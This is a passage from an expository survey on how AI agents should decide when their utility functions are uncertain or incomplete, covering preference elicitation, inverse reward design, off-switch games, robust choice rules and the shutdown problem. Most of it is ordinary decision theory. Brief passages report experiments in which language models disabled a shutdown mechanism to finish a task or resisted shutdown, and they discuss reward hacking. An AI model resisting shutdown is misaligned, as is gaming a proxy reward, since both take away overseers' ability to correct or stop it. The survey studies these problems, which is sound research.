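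They tested the procedure on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, learning the prior from four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015. The questions were usually well away from the point of indifference, where people find it hardest to answer. Some recommendations were much worse than average, including one at the looser threshold that lost 0.28. The test also treated the recorded utility functions as correct, so it doesn't measure how well the procedure works when patients give wrong answers.

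Chajewska and colleagues value each question as though it were the last, because computing the value of every possible series of questions is intractable. They also leave out the effort of answering, though they say it would be easy to add. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* builds on their work and makes the trade-off between effort and decision quality explicit.

The same trade-off now arises for language models whenever a user's request leaves something open. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language-model agents weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the effort of answering it. They tested this on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned baselines, and beat them by up to 1.36 utility points when answering took a lot of effort. Its main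 practical advantage is that nobody has to choose a new confidence threshold for each task.

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a simpler model. A user has a preference about each of n features of an output. The language model asks about k of them and guesses the rest, getting B wrong. The user's utility is

$$U=n-k-B$$

so a question costs as much as a correct feature is worth. If the preferences were independent coin tosses, half the guesses would be wrong and the expected utility would be (n − k)/2, which is highest when the model asks nothing. If the user's preferences on ten features always went together, one question would settle all of them and raise the expected utility from 5 to 9. So at this price, asking pays only if an answer also says something about preferences the model didn't ask about. If questions cost less than half a point each, they are worth asking even when the preferences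 are independent.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures how well an agent chooses its questions. The agent must make a plan from incomplete records. An "operator" holds the missing facts and answers only questions about specific objects. A solver labels each missing fact with its regret, so the benchmark does not rely on anyone's opinion about which questions were worth asking. These facts describe the situation and are easier to look up than a person's utilities, but the regret calculation would apply to both.

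### Treating the written utility function as evidence

All these methods assume that the agent knows which utilities are in doubt. But a designer who has forgotten something will hand over a function that looks complete, so the agent won't know to ask about what is missing. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggested that the robot should treat such a function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In the terms used here, the written function is a proxy utility. A good proxy leads to good behaviour in that environment but may be wrong anywhere else.

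Their robot describes each route by a list of features, φ, such as how much grass it crosses, and scores the route by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The designer writes down weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. The probability that the true weights are w is then

$$P(w\mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

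Here P(w) is the prior, and φ̃ is the average list of features the robot produces when it follows the written weights in the training environment. The product w⊤φ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights, and β is the designer's assumed skill. The normalising term Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every set of weights the designer could have written, so a candidate w doesn't become more probable just because all behaviour scores highly under it.

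In the paper's main example, a robot's designer thinks only of grass, dirt and a target, but the robot later comes across lava. The training environment has no lava, so the lava feature is zero there whatever the robot does, and the weight on lava has no effect on the fraction in the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns about the grass weight from the proxy, but its beliefs about the lava weight don't change.

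Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often entered the lava, while one that used the formula mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. All the methods had much more difficulty when the designer defined the reward on the output of a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and the target, since the classifier was likely to mistake at least some of the lava for the target.

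But averaging would not have kept the robot out of the lava. If the prior says lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix. They had the robot sample sets of weights from its beliefs and plan for the worst of them, so the experiment is good evidence for the inference but doesn't support averaging as a way of choosing. Planning for the worst would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing this.

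A more recent method also gives up averaging. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward for an action when the agent's estimates of the action's value disagree or when human ratings of it vary. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy while failing at what people wanted. However, the human ratings came from three simulated annotators, and the method assumes that disagreement is high wherever the reward is badly wrong. A missing attribute can break that assumption, because people's ratings of the delivery robot will agree if they have all forgotten about the people on the stairs.

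### No common scale

Another problem with averaging is that multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes how much it counts in the average, but not the preferences it represents. More evidence about a person's choices therefore cannot settle how to scale the function.

Suppose the owner's utility function is equally likely to be either of two candidates, one in which w0 is worth 10 and one in which it is worth 50. Compared with leaving the pads behind, taking them on the short way loses 2.6 points if w0 is 10 and gains 5.4 if w0 is 50. The average is a gain of 1.4, so the robot takes the pads. If we multiply every number in the first function by 3, the loss becomes 7.8 points and the average becomes a loss of 1.2, so the robot leaves the pads behind.

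The usual defence, which sets the best world at 100 and the worst at 0 in both functions so that nobody can triple one of them, assumes that the difference between those worlds matters equally whichever function is true. The owner's choices cannot confirm this, because rescaling either function doesn't change how well it fits them. We could just as well fix the worst world at 0 and the padded fall at 50. The first function would then be five times as large as before, and the robot would again leave the pads behind.

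Chajewska and colleagues make the same assumption when they give every woman's best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. This rule is reasonable for a clinic because it gives every patient equal weight, but it comes from a judgement about fairness rather than from the data. Setting limits on the utilities is not enough either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward of any outcome lies between −1 and 1, but one candidate could still span the whole range and another only a tenth of it.

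Planning for the worst case also requires a common zero point for the candidate utility functions. Adding 50 points to one candidate doesn't change how plans rank on average, because every plan gains equally, but it can change which candidate is the worst case. "Inverse Reward Design" therefore had to choose a zero point for the rewards in its Lavaland experiments. The robot did best when zero was set at the average behaviour in the training environment, though the paper expects the right choice to vary by situation.

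The best reply to the objection is to ask the owner more questions. Once the owner has said that a padded fall is worth more than 23, using the pads is best under every remaining candidate utility function, so rescaling any of them does not change the plan. The scale affects the choice of plan only while different candidates lead to different plans. But it also affects whether a question seems worth asking, so a designer still has to choose one.

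### When the robot lets a person decide

An assistant can use a person's knowledge by asking about a utility, or by proposing a plan and letting the person veto it. An assistance game models this kind of cooperation. The person and the assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows it, and the assistant must infer it from what the person does. Early versions had few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the approach to an environment with about 10^400 possible reward functions, so the number of candidates is no longer the obstacle it once was.

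The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the person, U, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

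where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of utility U. A rational person allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting then never does worse than acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it does strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The argument is the same as for the value of information, because a rational veto removes only the bad cases.

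People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who sometimes gives the wrong answer, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's utility, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when it is very uncertain and the person's answers follow the utilities closely, but not when it has a strong opinion and the person is likely to overrule it for no good reason. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

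Neth uses an example from Stuart Russell to show how little error in the answer it takes to make asking worse than acting. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking Alice is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth then supposes that Alice's answer has a small probability of being misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she doesn't know her own mind. The table applies the same calculation to the delivery robot, which must choose between taking the pads on the short way and leaving them behind.

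| Decision | Possible gain from acting | Act at once | Defer, with no errors | Deferring stops paying when errors exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, Rob unsure | −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Pads on the short way | −2.6 to 5.4 | 1.4 | 1.82 | 19% |
| Hotel, Rob confident | −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

In the last row, Rob should book without asking if Alice's answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because deferring commits Rob to following Alice's answer. If he could hear her answer and then choose freely, hearing it would never make him worse off, but at an error rate of 2% he would book regardless of her answer.

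Later work has changed the assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and shows that, for any belief and any pattern of irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis unrealistically represents an irrational person as minimising their own utility. In their version, the person tries to choose well but makes mistakes, and the robot learns from the person's choices. The robot then stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the person's utilities. Benavoli and colleagues add that people who have to choose between options they cannot rank will look irrational to the robot. The methods in "Keep a set of utility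 functions and choose robustly" address this problem.

Even when the user is rational, asking first is not always better. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files that works only on the old version of the operating system or only on the new one. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version is installed. Running old code on the old system is worth 3 points, and running new code on the new system is worth 5, but running new code on the old system crashes it and is worth −5. If the assistant asks only about new code, the user is right to allow the code only when the new system is installed. Given that response, asking about old code would only stop it from running on the old system, where it works. The assistant therefore does better to run old code without asking.

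These theorems are about agents that maximise expected utility, and nothing in the design of today's language models guarantees that the models do this. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those experiments do not refute the theorems, but we cannot rely on the theorems for assurance about such models.

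### When the learning stops

The incentive to defer comes from uncertainty, so it shrinks as the robot learns. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) works out what happens when the robot is certain and the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the person picks the action with probability p, and its value is μ(x) against μ(o) for switching off, deferring is worth

$$p\,\mu(x)+(1-p)\,\mu(o)$$

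This is a weighted average of the two values, so it can't exceed the larger one. A robot that has finished learning therefore has no reason to accept correction from someone who might be wrong.

A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that the robot should stop asking once it has correctly learned that its owner values a padded fall at 35, because further questions only waste the owner's time. Deliberately making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can keep it deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

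This reply works only if what the robot has learned is true, and that depends on the prior. Suppose the designer was too optimistic and put the utility of w0 between 25 and 50, when the owner's true value was 18. Pads are the better choice everywhere in that range, so the robot sees no value in asking. It takes the pads on every short trip and loses 0.2 × (23 − 18) = 1 point each time. If the owner volunteers that the value is below 23, a robot that allows for misleading answers will conclude that the owner has made a mistake, because its prior gave that possibility a probability of zero.

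Neth thinks this defeats the purpose of the off-switch game. The game was meant to spare designers from writing down the right reward function, but once answers can mislead, designers need the right prior over reward functions instead, which is presumably just as hard. He accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior may be right to overrule someone, but he worries about irreversible decisions, such as Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange. A robot that was confident enough in the plan could go ahead without asking.

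A wider prior helps with the padded fall. If the range runs from 0 to 100, one question at 23 corrects the robot. But a neutral prior is harder to define for a whole utility function. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) studies priors over the reward functions that fit a person's observed behaviour. It proves that a prior built for one environment can be biased towards one course of action in a different environment, even when the two differ only in how heavily they discount future rewards. No prior of this kind helps with an attribute that is missing from the model. In the first version of Lavaland, the robot could be uncertain about lava because lava was on its list of features. The delivery robot has no feature for people on the stairs, so it would never ask about them.

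## Keep a set of utility functions and choose robustly

A designer who has no good reason to choose one prior over another can do without a prior and have the agent keep every utility function that fits what the owner has said. For the delivery robot, this set has one function for each possible value, from 10 to 50, of w0, a padded fall on the short way. The agent knows that the true function is in the set but has no probabilities for the members, a situation that Hyafil and Boutilier (2012) call strict uncertainty in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*. A plan can have a different expected utility under each function, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between plans.

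### Four rules

Let U be the set of functions and EU_u(d) the expected utility of plan d under function u. The most cautious way to narrow the options is dominance. Plan d dominates plan d′ if

$$EU_u(d)\ge EU_u(d')\ \text{ for every } u\in U,\ \text{ with } EU_u(d)>EU_u(d')\ \text{ for at least one } u$$

The agent may then choose any plan that no other plan dominates. E-admissibility is usually stricter. It permits only plans that are best under at least one function in the set:

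$$\bigcup_{u\in U}\ \arg\max_{d}\, EU_u(d)$$

Maximin looks at the worst that each plan could be worth and picks the plan for which this is highest:

$$\arg\max_{d}\ \min_{u\in U} EU_u(d)$$

Minimax regret looks instead at how much the agent could lose by choosing the wrong plan. The regret of a plan under one function is its shortfall from the plan that is best under that function, and the rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

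$$R(d,u)=\max_{d'}EU_u(d')-EU_u(d),\qquad d^*=\arg\min_{d}\ \max_{u\in U}R(d,u)$$

Hyafil and Boutilier describe the largest regret as the regret the agent would suffer if an adversary chose the true utility function from the set. The table shows all four rules applied to the robot.

| Plan | Expected utility | Undominated | E-admissible | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, pads | 78 to 86 | yes | yes | 78 | 2.6 |
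| short, no pads | 80.6 | yes | yes | 80.6 | 5.4 |
| long, no pads | 79.2 | no | no | 79.2 | 6.8 |
| long, pads | 74.55 | no | no | 74.55 | 11.45 |

Dominance and E-admissibility both rule out the long way but don't settle whether the robot should wear pads. Under maximin, the robot leaves the pads behind, because going without them is worth 80.6 whatever the owner thinks of a padded fall. Under minimax regret, it wears them, because it loses at most 2.6 points by wearing them (if w0 is worth only 10) but up to 5.4 by leaving them behind (if w0 is worth 50).

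Maximin does not account for that second loss. It compares the plans' lowest values, even when these occur under different utility functions, and gives no weight to what a plan could gain. If w0 ranges from l to h, with l < 23 < h, maximin never selects the pads, however large h is. The largest regrets are 0.2(23 − l) with pads and 0.2(h − 23) without, so minimax regret selects the pads when the midpoint of the range is above 23. The midpoint here is 30, which is also the average for a Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over the range. With only one unknown number and two plans in contention, minimax regret and this Bayesian method agree.

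The rules also differ in how much they depend on a common scale, which was the main difficulty with averaging. Dominance and E-admissibility compare plans under one function at a time, so tripling one of the functions or adding 50 points to it makes no difference. Regret is a difference between two values of the same function, so adding a constant doesn't change it, but tripling the function does. If we triple the function in which w0 is worth 10, the largest regret from wearing pads rises to 7.8 and the robot leaves them behind. Maximin is sensitive to both changes.

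Minimax regret is also odd in that its advice can depend on plans the agent doesn't choose. Suppose plan A is worth 10 under one possible utility function and 4 under the other, and plan B is worth 5 and 8. A's largest regret is 4 and B's is 5, so the agent picks A. Adding plan C, worth 0 and 12, raises A's largest regret to 8, while B's stays at 5 and C's is 10, so the agent switches to B. Benavoli and colleagues describe path independence as a minimal requirement of rationality. It says that an agent that first narrows down part of the menu should end up with the same choice as one that compares everything at once. Dominance and E-admissibility satisfy this condition, but minimax regret breaks it here, because an agent that compared A with B, discarded B and then considered C would keep A. A planner that searches through plans in batches could therefore reach different answers depending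 on the order.

### Asking until the regret is small

The chosen plan's largest regret is 2.6 points, which guarantees that the plan is at most 2.6 points worse than the best one if the owner's true utility function is in the set. If that is too much, the robot can ask a question, remove the functions that conflict with the answer, and calculate again. Regret-based elicitation repeats this until the largest regret is small enough.

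If the robot asks whether w0 is worth more than 23, the largest regret falls to zero whichever way the owner answers. Asking about 30 reduces it to zero after a "yes" but only to 1.4 after a "no". Asking about 40 may not help, because a "no" leaves the largest regret at 2.6. These results resemble the ones for the value of information, but the robot did not need a prior to get them.

Braziunas and Boutilier calculate minimax regret in three stages. For each pair of outcomes, they find the utility function in the set that maximises the utility lost by choosing one instead of the other. An outcome's maximum regret is the largest of these losses from choosing it. The program recommends the outcome with the lowest maximum regret. The calculation treats the owner's answers as constraints on the numbers in the utility function.

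They also suggest asking people to compare two outcomes, which is easier than comparing an outcome with a gamble. For the robot, it is enough to ask whether the owner would rather have a padded fall on the short way or on the long way. The damage is the same, but the long way also leaves the robot low on energy, so the owner will presumably prefer the short way. The padded fall on the long way has a utility of 30, so w0 would then have to be worth at least 30, and the pads would be the best choice under every function left in the set.

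Bigger problems need more questions, but often fewer than one might expect. In *RIGA*, Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) study problems such as planning a tour of many cities when the user cares about several kinds of cost and the weight of each is unknown. Their program generates candidate sets of weights, finds a good tour for each with an ordinary solver, and has the user compare some of the tours. It then breeds new sets of weights from those that still fit the answers. On tours of 300 cities with seven kinds of cost, the user had to answer at most 25 questions. An earlier method needed 30 to 60 on tours of 150 cities with six kinds of cost.

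All of this assumes that the answers are consistent. People who answer standard gambles often contradict themselves, and a contradiction leaves no utility function in the set. Benabbou and colleagues describe an earlier program, NEMO-II, that discards the oldest answers until at least one function fits the rest, though the discarded answers may have been the correct ones.

### Carrying several objectives through an influence diagram

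Sometimes a utility function is incomplete because the trade-offs between objectives are unknown. A person may be able to score a plan on safety and speed, but not say how much speed is worth giving up for safety. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, keep the scores separate. Each entry in the utility table becomes a vector with one number for each objective. One vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

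The method is still variable elimination, but the factors now hold sets of vectors. To sum out a random variable, the algorithm multiplies each set by the relevant probability, adds vectors from the sets in every possible combination, and discards the dominated results. To eliminate a decision, it pools the vectors for the different options and discards the dominated ones. The result is a set of expected utility vectors, each with a policy that achieves it.

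In their example, an oil prospector can test a site before deciding whether to drill. She wants high profit and low environmental damage. Four policies remain.

| Policy | Expected profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test, and drill unless the result is the worst of the three | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test, and drill only on the best result | 11 | 12.78 |
| Neither test nor drill | 0 | 0 |

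The table also shows how E-admissibility can be stricter than dominance. Suppose a unit of damage is as bad as losing k units of profit. The top policy is best when k is below about 0.74, drilling without testing is best from there to about 1.41, and staying away is best above that. Drilling only on the best result is not best for any k, so it is not E-admissible, even though no other policy dominates it. If the prospector could choose at random, she would do better to drill without testing with probability 0.9 and otherwise stay away. This causes the same expected damage as drilling only on the best result and raises expected profit from 11 to 18.

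Mixtures like this one also complicate the algorithm. Take a set containing the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Halving each vector and adding the resulting set to itself produces a new vector, (0.5, 0.5). Marinescu and colleagues therefore count two sets as equivalent if, for every mixture of vectors from either set, some mixture from the other is at least as good. They prove that variable elimination gives the right answer up to this equivalence.

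The number of undominated vectors can become enormous, so the user can also state a few trade-offs. The prospector might say that she would drill if she knew the site held a moderate amount of oil, which would bring a profit of 50 and damage of 12. She is therefore willing to accept a unit of damage for about 4.2 units of profit. Drilling without testing earns 9 more than the third policy, drilling only on the best result, and does 1.42 more damage, or about 6.3 units of profit per unit of damage. Her answer therefore rules out the third policy without anyone having to fix k.

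Marinescu and colleagues tested how much such answers help by generating random influence diagrams and random trade-offs that were consistent with one another. The table shows their results for problems with five decisions. They tried each problem with ten different sets of trade-offs and limited each run to 20 minutes.

| Chance variables | Objectives | Trade-offs | Solved without trade-offs | Average set | Solved with trade-offs | Average set | Median set |
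|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 7 of 10 | 2,344 | 92 of 100 | 33 | 1 |
| 55 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 10 | 10,422 | 76 of 100 | 90 | 2 |
| 25 | 3 | 5 | 2 of 10 | 4,000 | 70 of 100 | 41 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 1 of 10 | 21,074 | 74 of 100 | 97 | 4 |

The averages cover only the problems that the algorithm solved, so the two columns don't describe quite the same problems, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In the first row, two trade-offs were enough to leave a single best vector in at least half of the solved cases. A single one-way trade-off reduced the average set for the second row's problems from 10,422 vectors to 268. The experiment doesn't show whether real people would give trade-offs as informative or as consistent as the random ones. Even with trade-offs, the algorithm solved none of the two-objective problems with 55 chance variables and ten decisions.

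Another option is to give up some precision. Marinescu and colleagues also tried keeping only enough vectors to come within 30% of every vector they dropped. For problems with 25 chance variables, five decisions and two objectives, this reduced the average number of vectors from 3,663 to 24. Marinescu and Wilson (2012), in *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, go further and record only the rough size of each probability and utility, as a power of some very small number. They prove that any finite set of such values is equivalent to a set of one or two, so the sets stay small. But this is too coarse for close decisions. The robot's utilities of 95 and 100 would probably count as the same size, and the decision about pads depends on the difference between them.

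### Where the edges of the set lie

Maximin and minimax regret both depend on the most extreme functions in the set, so they depend on where the designer put the limits. If the designer had set the robot's upper limit at 35 instead of 50, the midpoint would be 22.5 and the robot would leave the pads behind under minimax regret. The upper limit doesn't affect maximin, but the robot would take the pads under that rule if the lower limit were 24 instead of 10.

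The same problem arises when an agent learns its behaviour by trial and error. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to do well under the worst utility function in a set. They write the problem in terms of costs, which turns maximin into

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi}\ f_\xi(\lambda_\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's settings, λ_θ records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and ξ picks one cost function f from the set Ξ. The training algorithm alternates between adjusting ξ to make the current policy look as bad as possible and then adjusting θ to improve the policy against that cost function.

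They say a natural choice for Ξ is every utility function within some distance of the designer's best estimate, where the designer chooses the distance. If the distance is zero, the method is ordinary training with a single utility function. Suppose we estimate the utility of the robot's padded fall at 30. Under maximin, the robot then takes the pads for any distance up to 7 and leaves them behind for any larger distance. The method gives the designer no basis for choosing between these ranges.

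Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a policy that small changes no longer improve, though it may not be the best overall. In one experiment they fine-tuned a small language model to be helpful while keeping a measure of harm within limits, and the training objective fell as their theory predicted. They designed the experiments to check convergence, so the results provide much less evidence about whether a model trained this way behaves better when the designer's utility function is wrong.

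A defender of the robust view can point out that averaging with a prior that gives no probability to values below 25 is as much a choice of limit as using a set that stops there. Also, the robot's limits weren't arbitrary, because they came from the owner's preferences between gambles. And some conclusions, such as the choice of route, don't depend on the limits.

As with the problem of scale, asking the owner helps. If moving a limit would change the plan, the number behind that limit is worth checking. But neither a set of utility functions nor a prior helps with an attribute the designer forgot.

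### People who cannot rank two options

So far the set has represented the robot's uncertainty about a number the owner has in mind. But the owner may have no such number. In that case their preferences are incomplete, and the set describes the preferences themselves.

This is different from thinking that two plans are equally good. If the owner were indifferent between the two short plans, an extra point for leaving the pads behind would make them prefer the plan without pads. When preferences are incomplete, an extra point might not be enough. Here it raises the plan without pads from 80.6 to 81.6, which is inside the range from 78 to 86, so the owner still can't rank the plans.

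Poole and Mackworth defended completeness by saying that an agent has to act, and that acting reveals a preference. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forced choices can mislead a machine that learns from them. Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that the two are incomparable. In one of Benavoli and colleagues' simulated examples, a person has two utility functions. One option scores 9.1 on the first and 8.88 on the second, and another option scores 9.47 and 3.05. If she has to choose, she may weigh the two functions against each other, and she will then pick the second option only when the first function gets more than about 94% of the weight. But she may not use the same weights every time, so her choice may change.

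A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. Forcing people to rank options they can't compare could therefore make a robot less likely to accept their supervision, even when they have made no error.

People also reverse their choices when two options are too close to tell apart, but this matters less. If there is a single utility function and the options are nearly equal on it, picking the wrong one loses little utility. By contrast, picking the second option in the example above loses 5.83 points on the second function.

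As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people keep both options. In a simulation, they gave a learning program 100 choices of this kind among 60 options, and it recovered two utility functions that led to the same choices. It could recover only the order in which each function ranks the options. That is enough for E-admissibility, which depends only on which option ranks highest under each function, but not for minimax regret, which also depends on how much better that option is.

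### Shutting down a useful machine

Incomplete preferences may also help with the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. Benavoli and colleagues summarise results by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that show why this is hard. An agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. A robot whose goal is to make deliveries, for instance, does better if nobody switches it off halfway.

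Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between earlier and later shutdown but still prefer better outcomes among those with the same shutdown time. Such an agent might still block the shutdown button, so Thornley adds a form of dominance. The agent must not choose an option that is worse given some shutdown times and no better given any other. Blocking the button usually takes some effort, and if that effort makes the deliveries worse no matter when shutdown comes, the rule forbids it. The rule gives less guidance when blocking the button doesn't make the deliveries worse.

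Benavoli and colleagues first prove a version of Thornley's result, assuming that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task. The utility function is then the sum of a task term and a shutdown term. If the shutdown term is always higher for staying on, the robot resists the button, and if it is always higher for shutting down, the robot is useless. The shutdown term therefore has to depend on what the person has asked for.

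Even then, a fixed bonus for obeying isn't safe. With a bonus of 50 points, the robot would shut down when finishing the delivery was worth 40 but carry on when it was worth 60. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that obedience must have lexical priority, which means that the robot compares options on obedience first and looks at the task only to break ties. If s measures obedience and v the value of the task, then

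$$(s,v)\succ(s',v')\iff s>s'\ \text{ or }\ (s=s'\text{ and }v>v')$$

No number of deliveries can make up for disobeying. This gives up continuity, one of the six axioms behind the standard gamble.

Lexical priority becomes awkward when obedience is uncertain. Suppose driving around the building raises the chance of missing a shutdown signal from one in a billion to two in a billion. If the robot compares plans on their expected obedience first, no delivery is worth the extra risk, and it never leaves its charger. The designer could make the priority apply only once the signal has arrived. But then the priority gives the robot no reason to keep the signal working beforehand, and part of the problem was to keep the robot from interfering with the button.

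It is also unclear how to give a language model such a priority. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the developer's instructions in the system prompt might have lexical priority over the user's. But in the shutdown experiments they cite, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

### When several plans are left

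Dominance and E-admissibility need no common scale and no prior, but they can leave the agent with more than one plan. Two plans out of four is manageable, but a list of thousands of undominated vectors, as in the random influence diagrams, is too long to be useful. A few trade-offs usually shortened the list a great deal.

A more serious worry is that a permitted plan can be terrible. In Lavaland, the robot's beliefs allowed for the possibility that lava was good. Under a utility function that gives lava high utility, driving through it can be the best plan, so that plan is E-admissible. An agent that chose freely among E-admissible plans might therefore drive through lava, which its designers hoped uncertainty would prevent. A larger set of utility functions makes this worse, because it permits more plans.

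One reply is to shortlist the E-admissible plans and then apply maximin or minimax regret to the shortlist. In Lavaland, maximin would favour a route around the lava if one was on the shortlist. But the second rule again requires the utility functions to share a common scale, and it alone decides the disputed choices. For the delivery robot, the choice is no pads under maximin and pads under minimax regret.

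The choice of rule can determine whether a robot defers to a person. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who cannot tell two options apart and so may choose either. The value of deferring to that person is a set of numbers. Under the dominance rule, deferring is optimal if the lowest number is at least as high as the value of acting alone or doing nothing. Under E-admissibility, only the highest number has to meet that condition. A designer who wants a robot to defer more often therefore has a reason to prefer E-admissibility in this setting, even though its permissiveness is dangerous in Lavaland.

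If the robot can contact the owner, it can send them the shortlist and let them pick, so it doesn't have to choose a second rule. When two plans differ only in whether the robot wears pads, this takes one short message. An owner whose preferences are incomplete may have no reason to pick one over the other, but then either plan is acceptable to them.

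## Improve plans without searching for the best one

The methods so far all look for the best plan, but there are two separate reasons to give up this search. The philosopher John Pollock argued that outside toy problems there is no best plan, even for an agent that knows every utility exactly. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, was concerned with agents whose utility function contains errors. A thorough search may then find a plan that scores highly only because of an error, even if there are few plans and one clearly scores highest.

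### An office robot that has no best plan

Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, describes an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver the copy to one of two offices. It could deliver copies to both, but the second delivery would achieve nothing. Pollock says two plans compete weakly if carrying out both has a lower expected value than carrying out at least one of them alone. He then considers an obvious rule that an agent may adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected utility.

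Pollock gives no numbers, so the values here are invented. The delivery is worth 12 points, going to office 1 subtracts 2, and going to office 2 subtracts 4. Recharging the battery is worth 5 points, and refilling the printer is worth 4.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Deliver to both offices | 6 |
| Deliver to office 2 | 8 |
| Deliver to office 1 | 10 |
| Deliver to office 2, recharge | 13 |
| Deliver to office 1, recharge | 15 |
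| Deliver to office 2, recharge, refill the printer | 17 |
| Deliver to office 1, recharge, refill the printer | 19 |

Going to office 1 is better than going to office 2, but going to office 2 and then recharging is worth 3 points more than going to office 1. Those two plans still compete, so the rule excludes going to office 1. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still, but going to office 2, recharging and refilling the printer is even better. If there is always another worthwhile job to add, every plan has a better competitor, and under the rule the robot can't adopt any plan. Pollock considers this absurd and concludes that choosing rationally cannot mean finding the best plan.

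Pollock uses another example to argue that we can't leave recharging out of the comparison just because it has nothing to do with the delivery. An agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads fit in the truck at once, but the weight may damage the springs. Suppose each load is worth 50 points, each trip subtracts 10, and damage from overloading subtracts 20 on average. Moving both loads in one trip is worth 70, and moving either one alone is worth 40. The best plan is to make two trips, which is worth 80. This plan combines two errands with different goals, as the office robot's plan does, so if we forbid such combinations, the agent will overload the truck.

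We also can't sort plans into groups of alternatives and pick the best from each group. Suppose someone planning a wedding wants something borrowed and something blue, but not two of either. A borrowed blue scarf competes with a borrowed necklace and also with a blue ribbon, but the necklace and the ribbon don't compete with each other.

### Plans for the rest of the agent's life

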